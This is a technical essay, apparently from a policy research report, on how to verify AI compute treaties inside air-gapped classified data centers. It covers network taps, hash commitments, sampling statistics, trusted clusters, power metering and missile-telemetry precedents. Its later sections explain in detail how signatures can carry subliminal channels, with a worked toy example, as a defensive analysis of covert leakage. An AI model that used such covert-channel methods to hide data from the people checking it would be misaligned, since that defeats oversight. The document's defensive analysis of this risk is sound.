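In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya proposes putting the recorder on the network cables instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Cankaya works, published the paper in 2026 as a draft for experts to criticize.

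The recorder is a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Cankaya would use optical splitters, in which fused strands of glass divide the light between two outputs. A splitter contains no electronics, so both sides can examine one under a microscope. The processors behind it can belong to either side, because each side sees everything the other's equipment sends. Cankaya advises against trying to build a processor that two rival states would both trust.

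The taps would cover every cable into and out of a group of perhaps a few hundred chips. The table follows one batch of traffic.

| Step | What happens inside | What crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The tap copies the traffic and hashes it in batches | Hashes, going out |
| Self-check | The host state hashes its own copy, to confirm that the tap sent nothing but correct hashes | Nothing |
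| Storage | The host state keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each series of hashes represents | Nothing, or a version of the manifest with general labels |
| Challenge | The inspecting party's random choice of hashes arrives | The list of chosen hashes, coming in over a one-way link |
| Matching | The host state gives the chosen records to computers in an air-gapped room, which hash them again | Nothing |
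| Re-execution | The computers repeat the declared work, compare the results and apply the treaty's rules | Nothing |
| Verdict | The computers compare their verdicts | A short result, going out only if they agree |

The tap sends no time stamps, because their last digits could carry hidden data. Each side records when the hashes arrive.

If the host state cannot produce a record that matches its hash, it fails the challenge. If a re-run gives a different answer, investigators have to find out whether the host state lied about the job or a machine made an error. If the computers in the room give different results, no result leaves the room and investigators look into the discrepancy.

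Network taps are ordinary commercial equipment. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp its traffic. But nobody has built a version that two hostile states could share. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give a detailed design for one in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, and they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

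### Fitting the design to a 90-day contact interval

Cankaya and colleagues place their taps where a data center connects to the outside world, to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving. They acknowledge that this does not directly prevent the work itself. In a top-secret region, the results may never need to leave, because the users are on the same closed networks. The taps would therefore have to surround groups of chips inside the region, to capture traffic between the chips and those users as well.

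The original design sends hashes out continuously, which a sealed region could not do. The region could store the hashes instead, but there might be too many to review at each contact. Cankaya and colleagues consider a worst case in which every chip produces 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second and each token is sent in about 200 bytes of packaging. The example region would then generate 40 gigabytes of traffic a second, or 311 petabytes between contacts. At one hash per megabyte, the hashes would take up ten terabytes.

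A hash tree can reduce these hashes to a single 32-byte fingerprint that depends on every record. Software hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. To prove later that a particular record was in the set, the host state needs to show only about 39 other hashes, and it can do this inside the air-gapped room. Cankaya suggests having the taps sign these summaries so that the host state cannot drop hashes on their way to the inspecting party.

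In the example region, a 32-byte fingerprint of the record and a signature could leave every 90 days, which would be far easier to put through a release review than daily logs. But the fingerprint protects the record only once it leaves. Until then, the host state has 90 days to tamper with the tap and invent a more innocent history, so the tap would need seals and cameras. Releasing a fingerprint every day would shorten that period to one day and still total less than three kilobytes, plus signatures, between contacts.

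Storing the traffic is affordable. At the $90 for two terabytes that Baker and colleagues use in their estimate, 311 petabytes would cost about $14 million, less than half a percent of the $3 billion assumed earlier for the region's chips. The larger problem is secrecy. The archive would contain everything intelligence analysts had typed into a model for three months, making it a prime target for spies. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping records for perhaps only days, or having the inspecting party choose from the hashes early so that the host state can delete the rest. But with a 90-day contact interval, the host state would have to keep everything until the choice arrived.

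At a contact, the host state has to hand over its fingerprint of the records before it learns which ones the inspecting party will check. Otherwise it could falsify all the others. The inspecting party should not choose the records freely, because it could ask for those from the night of a military operation. Instead, each side could commit to a secret random number before the handover and reveal it after the handover, and the combined number would select the sample.

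If the contact lasts long enough for the computers to finish their work, the result can leave at once. Otherwise, it has to wait for the next contact, and evidence of a violation on day 1 would not reach the inspecting party until day 180.

### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction *f* of the records is false. A record picked at random is true with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent picks are all true with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

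**1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ**

| Records checked | If 5% are false | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 95.2% | 44.7% | 5.7% |
| 300 | Nearly 100% | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 95.0% |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so three hundred random checks provide as much information about a trillion records as about a million. Random sampling therefore requires few checks even in a very large region.

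The formula assumes that the sample is random, that the set includes all the work and that checking a false record always exposes it. If checks exposed only half of the false records they examined, 300 checks would catch a 1% violation 78% of the time instead of 95%.

The inspecting party should sample computing time rather than traffic records, by picking a chip and a moment at random and asking what that chip was doing. A training run on 5,000 chips would use 5% of the example region's computing time, but it might send very little traffic past the taps. If it accounted for one in 100,000 traffic records, 300 samples would have only a 0.3% chance of finding it. To support sampling by computing time, the host state would need a manifest that covered all 216 million chip-hours.

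With that change, 300 clean checks would show with 95% confidence that the host state had falsified no more than about 1% of the region's chip-hours. One percent equals 1,000 chips running for the whole interval, or about 7 × 10²⁴ operations at the rate assumed earlier for a B200, which is just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Three thousand clean checks would lower the limit to about 100 chips.

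#### Mistakes that look like cheating

Honest records will sometimes fail too, because machines make errors and people mislabel jobs. If one honest record in a thousand failed, 300 checks per contact interval would have a 26% chance of finding at least one failure, rising to 70% over a year of four intervals. A state that secretly falsified one record in a thousand would produce the same pattern of failures.

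Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A treaty would soon collapse if it treated every mismatch as a breach, but it would deter nobody if it excused them all. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then investigating the suspicious area more closely, and, as a last resort, pausing the chips involved. In a top-secret region, each step might require the host state to release more information than a pass or fail result.

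With a larger sample, the rule could tolerate more mismatches. Suppose the computers checked 3,000 records and reported a failure only if more than ten did not match. An honest state with one bad record in a thousand would average three mismatches and fail less than once in a thousand audits. A state that falsified 1% of its records would have about 30 mismatches and would almost never pass. But a state could falsify an extra 0.2% of its records, the work of about 200 chips, and still pass most of the time.

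### Making a re-run match

Two runs of the same AI model on the same input can give slightly different answers. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. These differences would make honest records fail verification and would also let a cheater hide data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

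Cankaya would have the host state record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment during normal use. Baker and colleagues add that the host state must save the starting values of any random number generators. They also suggest using whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition does not matter.

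A matching re-run shows that the declared job produces the declared output, but not that the job needed all the chip time the host state claimed for it. A state that overstated this time could use the difference for hidden work. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The state could claim to have run the same job more often than it did, submit a program with steps it never executed, or choose outputs it could predict without running the full model. Inspection software can look for duplicates and request intermediate results, but steps that do nothing useful are harder to detect.

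### Who secures a trusted cluster

The re-runs need computers that both sides accept. Baker and colleagues call these machines a trusted cluster and divide responsibility for them according to what each side fears. The inspecting party needs to know that the results have not been falsified, so it supplies, physically secures and operates the chips and other equipment. The host state controls the space around the equipment. It blocks wires and radio signals, supervises the operators, searches them when they leave, and limits how much information goes out.

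The cluster could be at a shared site, but the secret data would then have to be sent there. For a top-secret region, the cluster would almost certainly have to be inside the region. Its operators would then be foreigners working next to classified systems, which US maintenance rules alone would make difficult.

Cankaya would put at least three small clusters in the room, one trusted by the host state, one by the inspecting party and one by a third party. They would differ in hardware, software and suppliers, so a single flaw would be unlikely to affect them all. Each would receive the same records and instructions, and a result could leave the room only if all their outputs matched. The inspecting party's cluster therefore could not send out a secret unless the host state's cluster produced the same message.

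Not all of these machines have to be powerful. A small, simple computer can hand the work to an ordinary, untrusted AI chip. If the computer does not reveal the answer that the host state declared, the chip has to do the calculation to produce a match. The arrangement is far from ready, and Scher and Thiergart describe mutually trusted computing infrastructure as "a tall order".

### Power meters as a check on completeness

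Sampling cannot expose work that is missing from the record, but power meters can, because all computing uses electricity. If the meters show that the chips were busy when the manifest lists them as idle, the manifest is missing some work. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare meter readings with the manifest.

The simplest is to count the hours when each chip was active and work out how many of them the declared jobs can explain:

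**chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × efficiency)**

Efficiency is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, and a small error in estimating it matters. Suppose the host state runs its jobs at 40% efficiency and the inspecting party assumes 44% was possible. The declared work would then explain only 91% of the time, and the remaining 19.6 million chip-hours in the example region would look suspicious. The forbidden 5,000-chip run would need only a little over half that amount. If the inspecting party instead assumed 40% and the host state secretly achieved 44%, the host state would have the same amount of time for hidden work.

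Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from the energy used. But chips need different amounts of energy for different number formats and for moving data in and out of memory, and their efficiency depends on clock speed and temperature. Meta saw the speed of one training run vary by 1–2% with the time of day. The remaining method compares the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. Inspectors would need similar chips to find out what pattern to expect, and a host state might be able to imitate it.

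One meter for the whole building would be cheap, but it would also measure cooling, storage and other equipment. The example region draws about 215 megawatts and the 5,000-chip run would use 11, so an error of more than 5% could hide the run. Meters on all 12,500 servers would be more precise, but inspectors would still have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also treats power, heat and network traffic measured from outside only as clues. It says reasonable assurance will probably require some combination of cameras, features in the chips and inspectors on site. Power meters are therefore best for checking claims that a large group of chips was idle, because the expected reading is low and efficiency hardly matters.

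### Does the air gap help the inspecting party?

The design by Cankaya and colleagues needs an air gap, which most discussions treat as an obstacle to verification, because it works only if the chips can communicate solely through the taps. A commercial data center with thousands of customers would have to create that isolation, whereas the owner of a top-secret region has already removed the internet connection, limited the exits and posted guards at the doors.

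Having fewer connections out of a group of chips reduces the number of taps needed and may also restrict what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart discuss groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry text for users but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. A 5,000-chip training run would need about 40 such groups and could not run efficiently across them. An operator who already controls every cable could impose this limit more easily than a public cloud could.

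The counterargument is that a treaty has to restrain the owner, while an air gap only keeps outsiders from getting in and secrets from getting out without the owner's permission. An employee with the owner's approval could carry a trained model out on one drive, or the military could use the model without moving it. The same secrecy might also prevent inspectors from checking the walls and cables.

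An existing air gap therefore makes verification easier, but it doesn't make the owner more trustworthy. The inspecting party would need to check the exits itself before counting the air gap as evidence, preferably around groups of chips as well as around the region.

It could then be fairly confident that nothing large had bypassed the taps. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys unintended ways for data to leave a building and assumes that the owner is the attacker. It concludes that inspectors should aim to limit leaks to a few thousand bits a second, because stopping them completely would be much harder and more expensive. At 5,000 bits a second, leaking a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years.

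At that rate, about five gigabytes could still leave in one contact interval, which is a small part of a leading model but a lot of text. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% as much as the monitored cluster. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has yet built and attacked a prototype.

### Secret models on a rival's equipment

The hardest objection to the whole approach comes from the host state, because each re-run would load a secret model and real classified requests into a room containing the rival's computers. A leak of a few thousand bits a second from the main halls might be tolerable, but Cankaya warns that even a few bits from this room could matter. No examination could prove to the host state that the rival's chips had no hidden functions.

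The main reply is that the rival's machines cannot communicate. They sit in a room that may need to hold only three racks, so the host state can shield it much more heavily than an entire data center. They receive a few hundred or a few thousand records out of billions, and nothing leaves unless the host state's own computer approves it. The host state could also keep the equipment permanently, but the inspecting party then couldn't examine its machines for tampering.

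A rival's machine could still disagree on purpose, and the missing result would give the inspecting party one bit of information. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on the number of such faults, with an investigation if they exceed it.

An accurate verdict can also reveal a secret, depending on what the program checks for. Suppose the inspecting party supplied a program that failed any record mentioning a certain submarine. A "fail" would reveal that the host state's analysts had asked about it. Both sides would need to approve every program before it ran, and the host state would have to check each one for leaks of this kind.

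#### Proofs that reveal no data

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for the rival's equipment in the room. It is a mathematical way to prove that a calculation on hidden data gave a certain result, without revealing the data. The host state would run the calculation on its own computers and produce a proof that the inspecting party could check. Cankaya treats this as a second option in case the technology matures.

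Each proof takes a lot of computation, but proving a sample is manageable. The zkLLM system needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one chip would take less than three days to produce 300 proofs and about four weeks to produce 3,000. Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as long for a model 100 times larger, if the trend measured on smaller models continues. Three or four chips could then produce 3,000 proofs in one contact interval.

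These figures are for running a finished model, not training one. Current proof systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips usually round fractions, so a proof may not match the recorded output exactly. Reproducing the rounding inside a proof is still an open problem. Most systems would also require the host state to disclose its model's structure, such as the number of layers, which a military might consider secret.

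The inspecting party would need to check the proofs on its own computers outside the region. If the host state let out only fingerprints and a pass-or-fail result, someone would have to check the proofs inside, and the inspecting party would again have to trust a machine it could not see.

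## Missile telemetry tapes and signed sensors: two arms-control precedents

In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other recordings of the data their missiles sent back during test flights. This is probably the closest precedent for taking records out of a secret military program at intervals and handing them to a rival. The second precedent is work at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which spent nearly two decades studying how one state can trust data from sensors on another's territory. That work also found that digital signatures can contain a covert channel, which is one reason a reviewer might refuse to let signed chip reports out of a top-secret region.

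### Tapes of every missile test

During a test flight, a missile radios instrument readings, such as its acceleration, to the ground. Rivals intercepted this stream of data, called telemetry. A 2016 US Department of Defense history of American collection efforts describes telemetry as a critical source on how foreign missiles performed. The National Security Agency (NSA) took charge of collecting it in 1959.

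A state could frustrate the listeners by encrypting its telemetry. SALT II, a 1979 arms treaty that never entered into force, banned encryption only where it impeded verification, and the Reagan administration later accused Moscow of breaking that rule. START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of July 1991, left less to judgment. After every flight test of a long-range missile launched from land or from a submarine, the testing state owed the other side a package of data. The US State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* lists what it had to contain:

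- tapes of all the telemetry the missile had broadcast, and of any data it had stored on board, if the testing state recovered them
- a summary of each tape that identified any gaps and, where possible, explained them
- "interpretive data" on how the missile packed its readings into the signal, with the names and conversion factors of the readings that showed its acceleration and the moments when stages and warheads separated
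- an acceleration profile with at least five values a second, each accurate to better than a tenth of a meter per second squared.

The package had to arrive through diplomatic channels within 65 days of the flight. The original deadline was 50 days, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*. States could send original tapes or copies. An annex, the US State Department's *Provision of Tapes and Data Associated with the Analysis of Telemetric Information*, also allowed other recording media. If the recipient found a tape incomplete or unreadable, the sender had 45 days to explain the problem or send a new copy.

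Each state also had to demonstrate its playback equipment, offer it for sale and train the other side to use it. Russia supplied such machines, and the NSA processed Russian tapes on them from 1994 to 2009, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Cold War Telemetry Processing Unit*.

START I allowed a state to encrypt missile telemetry only during tests of retired missile types and during two tests a year of one current type. The state had to name that current type in advance and could not choose another until it had retired it. In these tests, it could encrypt only data about the front section, and only after that section had separated from the rest of the missile. Data about the stages and the warhead-release mechanism always had to be readable. Those data helped the other side estimate how heavy a payload the missile could carry and how many warheads it released.

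A treaty on classified clouds could copy much of this paperwork. An exported chip log would need to come with a description of its format, an explanation of any gaps and a deadline for answering complaints. The host state would probably also want a ban on publication like the one in the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*.

### How New START narrowed the exchange

START I expired on December 5, 2009, while the United States and Russia were negotiating its successor. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported during the talks that Russia no longer wanted to share telemetry because it was building new missiles and the United States was not. Senators were pressing the Obama administration to keep the exchange. New START, which entered into force in February 2011, kept a much smaller version. It provided for an exchange on equal terms covering up to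 five launches a year, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Launches covered | Every flight test | An agreed number each year, the same for both sides |
| Deadline | 65 days after the flight | 60 days after the yearly decision on the exchange |
| Encryption | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Banned only on launches that the testing state might share |
| Data broadcast by reentry vehicles, which carry the warheads | On the tapes, but without a description of the format | Excluded |
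| Acceleration profile | Required | Not required |

The rules on encryption and reentry vehicles come from the treaty's telemetry annex, which the US Department of Defense publishes. The two sides did not use the full allowance at first. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) set the number for 2012 at one launch each, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange* reports the same number for the following year. An agreement published with the Commission's *On Procedures for Conducting Demonstrations of Recording Media* (2012) further limited the data to the period between first-stage ignition and the command to separate the payload.

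The delay also grew. From 2015, the two sides had the first 120 days of each year to discuss the previous year's launches. If they decided on the last of those days and then took the full 60 days to deliver the data, data from a January 1 launch would arrive about 18 months after it.

This was acceptable under New START because the treaty did not limit payload weight, so neither side needed telemetry to check its central limits. The two sides exchanged telemetry mainly to build confidence. A treaty that relied on exported records as its main evidence would need stricter rules.

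The testing state also had to indicate before a launch whether it might share the data, and it could hide the telemetry of any launch whose data it withheld. The same freedom to choose would defeat a system of sampled AI records, which works only if the host state cannot pick the sample.

The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) records that the United States and Russia extended the treaty for five years in February 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 over the war in Ukraine, and in June the United States announced that it would withhold telemetry in response. The treaty allowed no second extension, and it expired on February 5, 2026. An exchange that needs a new decision every year is easy to stop, and a treaty on AI chips could lose its evidence the same way during a crisis.

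### Why secret programs could release the tapes

The country receiving a telemetry tape already had much of the data on it. *Telemetry Signal Parameters* (1990), from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, treats an exchange of tapes as an enhancement to the signals the agency was collecting itself. Handing over a tape therefore gave away less than it might seem to, and the recipient could check the tape against its own data to catch a forgery. The Federation of American Scientists explains that when a reentry vehicle stored data on board, the testing state also had to broadcast some of the measurements where possible, partly so that the other side could confirm that the tapes were authentic.

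A sealed AI cluster broadcasts nothing, so the inspecting party has no recording of its own to compare with an exported log. Daily hash commitments could partly substitute for a broadcast, but they would not show that the log was accurate when the host state wrote it.

Satellites and radars can also detect missile launches, so the recipient knew how many telemetry tapes to expect. Chip logs lack this rough check on completeness. From outside, the 5,000-chip training run in the example region would look like a small change in a busy site's electricity use, if it showed at all.

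Secrets were also easier to separate from the shared data in missile telemetry than they would be in chip logs. Engineers could share a rocket stage's acceleration and still protect the warhead's design, because different instruments on different parts of the missile produced the two sets of data. In a chip log, the hours of operation are both the evidence the inspecting party wants and a clue to what the military was doing. The log of a top-secret region would also cover real operations, while the telemetry came only from test flights.

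The missile negotiators could also accept slower verification. A missile takes years to develop and deploy, so a telemetry tape that arrived after 65 days was still useful. A large AI training run can finish in 90 days, so the same delay could last for most of the run.

Equal numbers and small volumes are the conditions a treaty could most easily reproduce. Officials could examine each missile tape before releasing it, and a cluster could similarly release one short statement per contact interval.

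### Sealed sensors on a rival's territory

A ban on nuclear tests raised a different difficulty, because the evidence had to come from instruments inside the country under suspicion. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a proposal to fit seismometers into a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. The seismometers would probably detect any attempt to dig them out. They would send about 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes) a day.

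The host state wanted to read every message before it left, in case the sensor was also being used to spy. The inspecting party wanted proof that the host had not invented or altered the readings. Ordinary encryption would have provided that proof, but it would have prevented the host from reading the messages.

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, worked on what he called authentication without secrecy. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) summarizes how it works. In one of his examples, each reading is 48 bits long.

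1. The sensor adds 16 zeros to the reading. The inspecting party knows to expect them.
2. It encrypts all 64 bits with a secret key in the sealed package, so that every bit of the output depends on every bit of the input.
3. The host decrypts the message with a second key, which can only decrypt. It confirms that the message contains what it should and nothing else, then forwards the encrypted version.
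4. The inspecting party decrypts it too and looks for the zeros.

The host can read every message but cannot produce one. If it altered a message or made one up, the decrypted version would end in 16 zeros only by luck. Of the 2⁶⁴ possible messages, 2⁴⁸ are valid, so the chance is

**2⁴⁸ ÷ 2⁶⁴ = 1 in 65,536**

If a single key both encrypted and decrypted the messages, anyone holding it could forge them, so the host would have had to wait until each message had been sent before receiving the key. Until then, it would have had to trust that the message contained nothing extra. With two keys, the host can check each message before it is sent. A signed chip report follows the precedent of these sensors, using a modern digital signature that does the same job but leaves the message in plain text.

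If officials had created the sensor's secret key, their government could later disown an awkward message by claiming that one of them had defected and that someone had forged it. The designers therefore had the sensor package generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it. AI chips, by contrast, get their keys at the factory, where no inspecting party is watching.

Each side also suspected equipment the other had built. Anderson mentions a "cut and choose" approach, in which one side builds several devices and the other takes some apart before accepting the rest. This suits chips fairly well because a region would contain thousands of identical ones, but a small hidden function would be hard to find among 80 billion transistors.

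*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) goes a step further by linking two or more authentication systems so that each participant needs to trust only the part it supplied. Nobody can forge a message undetected unless all the parties conspire, and the data can convince an outside arbiter as well as the two states. That would help in a dispute over a failed chip check, because an inspecting party that held the only key could have fabricated the failure. Sandia later recommended public-key authentication for the worldwide sensor network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*.

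### One hundred missiles in 1,000 silos

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a plan the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were occupied. Trucks would move 100 missiles around the field at random and make other trips empty, so an attacker who wanted to destroy all 100 would have to hit all 1,000 silos.

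A Soviet sensor in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, sign a one-bit answer (yes or no), and send it to Moscow through an American facility. The Americans could read the message and confirm that it contained no other information.

Simmons discovered that a sensor's signature could carry hidden information, and he called this a subliminal channel. Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify the sensor's silo, because ten bits can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, places. If each of the 100 "yes" messages hid its sensor's location this way, Moscow could cut its target list from 1,000 silos to 100.

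The NSA accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice, according to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), which retells Simmons's account. The United States never used the scheme, and Simmons attributed this to its cost. Some of the background may be wrong. The blog connects the scheme to SALT II, but one reader doubted that the treaty limited Minuteman missiles in this way, and the blog suggests Simmons may have been thinking of the MX missile. The signatures have the same weakness with either missile.

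### How a valid signature carries a hidden message

Simmons illustrates the idea with a sensor that secretly has two encryption keys. The sensor encrypts a reading with the first key to send a hidden 0 and with the second to send a hidden 1. The host gets the correct reading when it decrypts the message either way, so it sees nothing wrong. The inspecting party knows both keys, so it can tell which one the sensor used.

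Many signature schemes offer far more than two choices, because they mix a new random number into every signature. The same report then has a huge number of valid signatures, and the host cannot tell whether the chip picked its number at random. If the chip chooses among *N* of them, it can convey

**hidden bits = log₂ *N***

A chip can convey ten bits by choosing among 1,024 valid signatures. Anderson explains how to do this with the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a US government standard. The chip and its accomplice agree in advance which ten bits of the signature will hold the message. The chip then tries random numbers until those bits match the message, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average.

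A faster method uses the random number itself as the message. In the scheme that DSA is based on, invented by Taher ElGamal, a signature on the report *m* consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*. The signer picks a random *r* and calculates

***x* = *ω*ʳ (mod *p*)**

It then finds the *y* that satisfies

***m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1)**

Here *p* and *ω* are public, *u* is the chip's private key, and "mod" means the remainder after division. An accomplice who knows *u* can solve the second equation for *r*.

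A toy example has *p* = 23, *ω* = 5 and a private key *u* = 3. To sign the report 4 and hide the number 7 in the signature, the chip sets *r* = 7. That gives *x* = 17 and *y* = 9, since 3 × 17 + 7 × 9 = 114, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 22. The host checks the signature and finds it valid. The accomplice, who knows *u*, solves the same equation for *r* and recovers the 7. In practice the numbers have hundreds of digits, and the host cannot solve for *r* without the private key.

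This method can hide a couple of hundred bits in a signature, according to Simmons's 1998 history, whereas the earliest subliminal channels carried only a couple of bits. But an accomplice who knows the private key can also forge the chip's reports, which would undermine their value as evidence if the host state found out that the accomplice had the key. The trial-and-error method is slower but leaves the private key in the chip.

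Simmons called DSA the most hospitable setting for hidden messages yet found, according to a copy of his abstract posted to the Cypherpunks mailing list (1993). *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* describes a module that engineers nevertheless built on the same standard to authenticate treaty data. Chips commonly sign their attestation reports with ECDSA, a later relative of DSA that also uses a random number.

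### The same trick with 100,000 chips

If every chip in the example region signed one report per contact interval and hid ten bits in it, the reports would carry a million hidden bits, or 125 kilobytes, per interval. More reports or a better method of hiding bits would increase the amount.

| Hidden bits per signature | One report per chip every 90 days | One report per chip every day |
|---|---|---|
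| 10 | 125 kilobytes | 11 megabytes |
| 200 | 2.5 megabytes | 225 megabytes |

Even at the highest of these rates, a one-terabyte model would take more than a thousand years to leak out. But 125 kilobytes can hold about 20,000 words of plain text, or nearly 4,000 encryption keys of 256 bits each. One such key would fit into the signatures of 26 chips.

The danger depends on who wrote the signing code. An American chip in a Chinese military cluster poses much the same risk as the Soviet sensor in an American silo. The US government has less to fear from American chips in its own cloud regions, unless a treaty requires them to run monitoring firmware that the other side wrote or helped to write. In either case, the danger exists only if the part of the chip that signs reports can also access information worth stealing.

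A host state that exports original attestation reports therefore has to control or remove the randomness in their signatures and every other free choice in the file. The order of 100,000 reports alone could encode about 1.5 million bits, or 190 kilobytes, which is more than the signatures could at ten bits each. Sorting the reports by serial number easily removes that channel. Any field that the chip fills with its own random number is harder to deal with, because the host cannot change a signed field without invalidating the signature.

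Desmedt (1988) warns in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* that a sender can also hide information in the exact timing of its messages. The air gap closes this channel if the host deletes any unnecessary time stamps, because a disc that a courier carries out every 90 days does not otherwise preserve that timing.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Only one valid signature

The cleanest remedy is a signature scheme that allows exactly one valid signature per report. Anderson suggests RSA, an older method whose basic form uses no random number. The host checks the signature with the public key, and if it passes, the chip had no other valid signature to choose. Some versions of RSA add random padding, so a treaty would have to specify one that does not.

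If the chip kept using ECDSA but calculated the "random" number from the report by a fixed rule, the host would need the chip's private key to confirm that it had followed the rule. An honest chip would always produce the same signature for the same report, but other signatures for that report would still be valid.

RSA signatures are longer, at 384 bytes for a common key size, but the full set from the example region would still total only 38 megabytes. Replacing the keys would be harder. The chips would need new private keys and firmware that supports the new scheme, and someone both states trusted would have to certify 100,000 new keys. If the chips could sign only with their factory keys, the change would have to wait for the next generation of hardware.

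#### Random numbers that neither side controls

The host can instead take part in choosing the random number. Desmedt makes the host country an "active warden", which changes parts of the messages passing through it without destroying the proof that they are genuine. His signature protocol works roughly as follows.

1. The chip picks a random number and gives the host a commitment to it, which fixes the number but keeps it hidden.
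2. The host picks a random number of its own and sends it to the chip.
3. The chip multiplies the two, uses the result in its signature and reveals its original number to the host.
4. The host checks that the chip followed the rules. It then randomly flips some signs in the signature, which removes the last of the chip's choices, and releases it.

The product is unpredictable as long as at least one of the numbers is truly random, so the chip cannot use it to encode a hidden message. The host never learns enough to forge a signature.

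Under this protocol, the chip and a host computer must exchange messages for every report, and chipmakers would have to build the protocol into their firmware. Desmedt considered the signature version less practical than his system for one-time authentication. That system does not suit exported reports, because the receiver has to query the sender during the check, and its queries would take 90 days to reach the example region.

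A chip could still send a hidden message by stopping halfway through the exchange. The host would notice, but the inspecting party would still see a missing report. In the example region, about 500 chips fail between contacts. If malicious firmware could choose which 500 stopped reporting, the pattern could convey about 4,500 bits, enough for 17 encryption keys. The host could hide the pattern by reporting only the number of failed chips, but the inspecting party needs their serial numbers to know which chips to look for. A chip's public key can also contain a few chosen bits, although that works only once per key. Simmons (1998), in *Results concerning the bandwidth of subliminal channels*, asked whether anyone could reduce such a channel to exactly zero.

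The NSA thought the problem was easy to prevent, which seems reasonable for a sensor that existed only on paper, since both sides could still have changed the design. That opinion is less reassuring for 100,000 chips that are already installed and whose maker chose the signature scheme with other customers in mind.

#### Keeping the signatures inside

The host state can also keep the original reports in the region and release only a verdict. A pass or fail for the whole region is a single bit, and malicious chips could influence it only by causing a failure that the host would investigate. Separate verdicts for each chip would again reveal the pattern of missing reports.

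The verdict could include a hash commitment to the full set of reports, for use at a later visit. Malicious chips could still try different signatures until some bits of the hash matched secret data, but each additional bit would double the number of attempts needed. Forcing 40 bits would take about a trillion attempts. The host state would risk leaking a few dozen bits instead of a million.

This remedy would work with today's chips and would be the easiest for a release reviewer to approve. The drawback is that the inspecting party would again have to rely on whoever ran the verifier inside the region.

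## Cleared national bodies as go-betweens

If the signed reports stay inside a top-secret region, someone there has to check them, which is the go-between's job. Its staff hold the host state's security clearances, check the chips within the boundary and send out a short finding. Machines, such as a verifier with its own signing key, could do some of the work, but people would still have to guard them. The Chip Security Act would let a trusted American company vouch for exported chips in much the same way.

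### One interval in the example region

The go-between would start with a list of the region's 100,000 chips and their public keys. On day 0, a courier would bring it new revocation data and reference values. Because its verifier would be on the same side of the air gap as the chips, it could query them from then on as easily as an online service could.

This solves most of the freshness problem. The staff can challenge the chips at a moment nobody else knows in advance and demand a reply within seconds. Suppose the host state ran unapproved firmware on 5,000 chips for nine of the 90 days. One surprise challenge would have a 10% chance of falling within those nine days. Thirty challenges at independent random moments would have a much better chance of catching it:

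**1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%**

The chips would send three million replies, and none of them would have to leave the region.

The staff would also count the hardware. At a minute per server, two people could scan all 12,500 servers in about 26 working days. The staff would watch five or six failed chips being destroyed on an average day and check a random sample of the activity records. Keeping two people on site day and night takes 4,320 hours per interval, or about nine full-time staff.

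On day 90, the finding could be as short as this:

| Line | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Declared chips still present | 99,500 |
| Chips destroyed while staff watched | 500 |
| Did every surprise challenge succeed? | Yes |
| Did every sampled record match? | Yes |
| Did any training run exceed the limit? | No |
| Was any area closed to the staff? | No |

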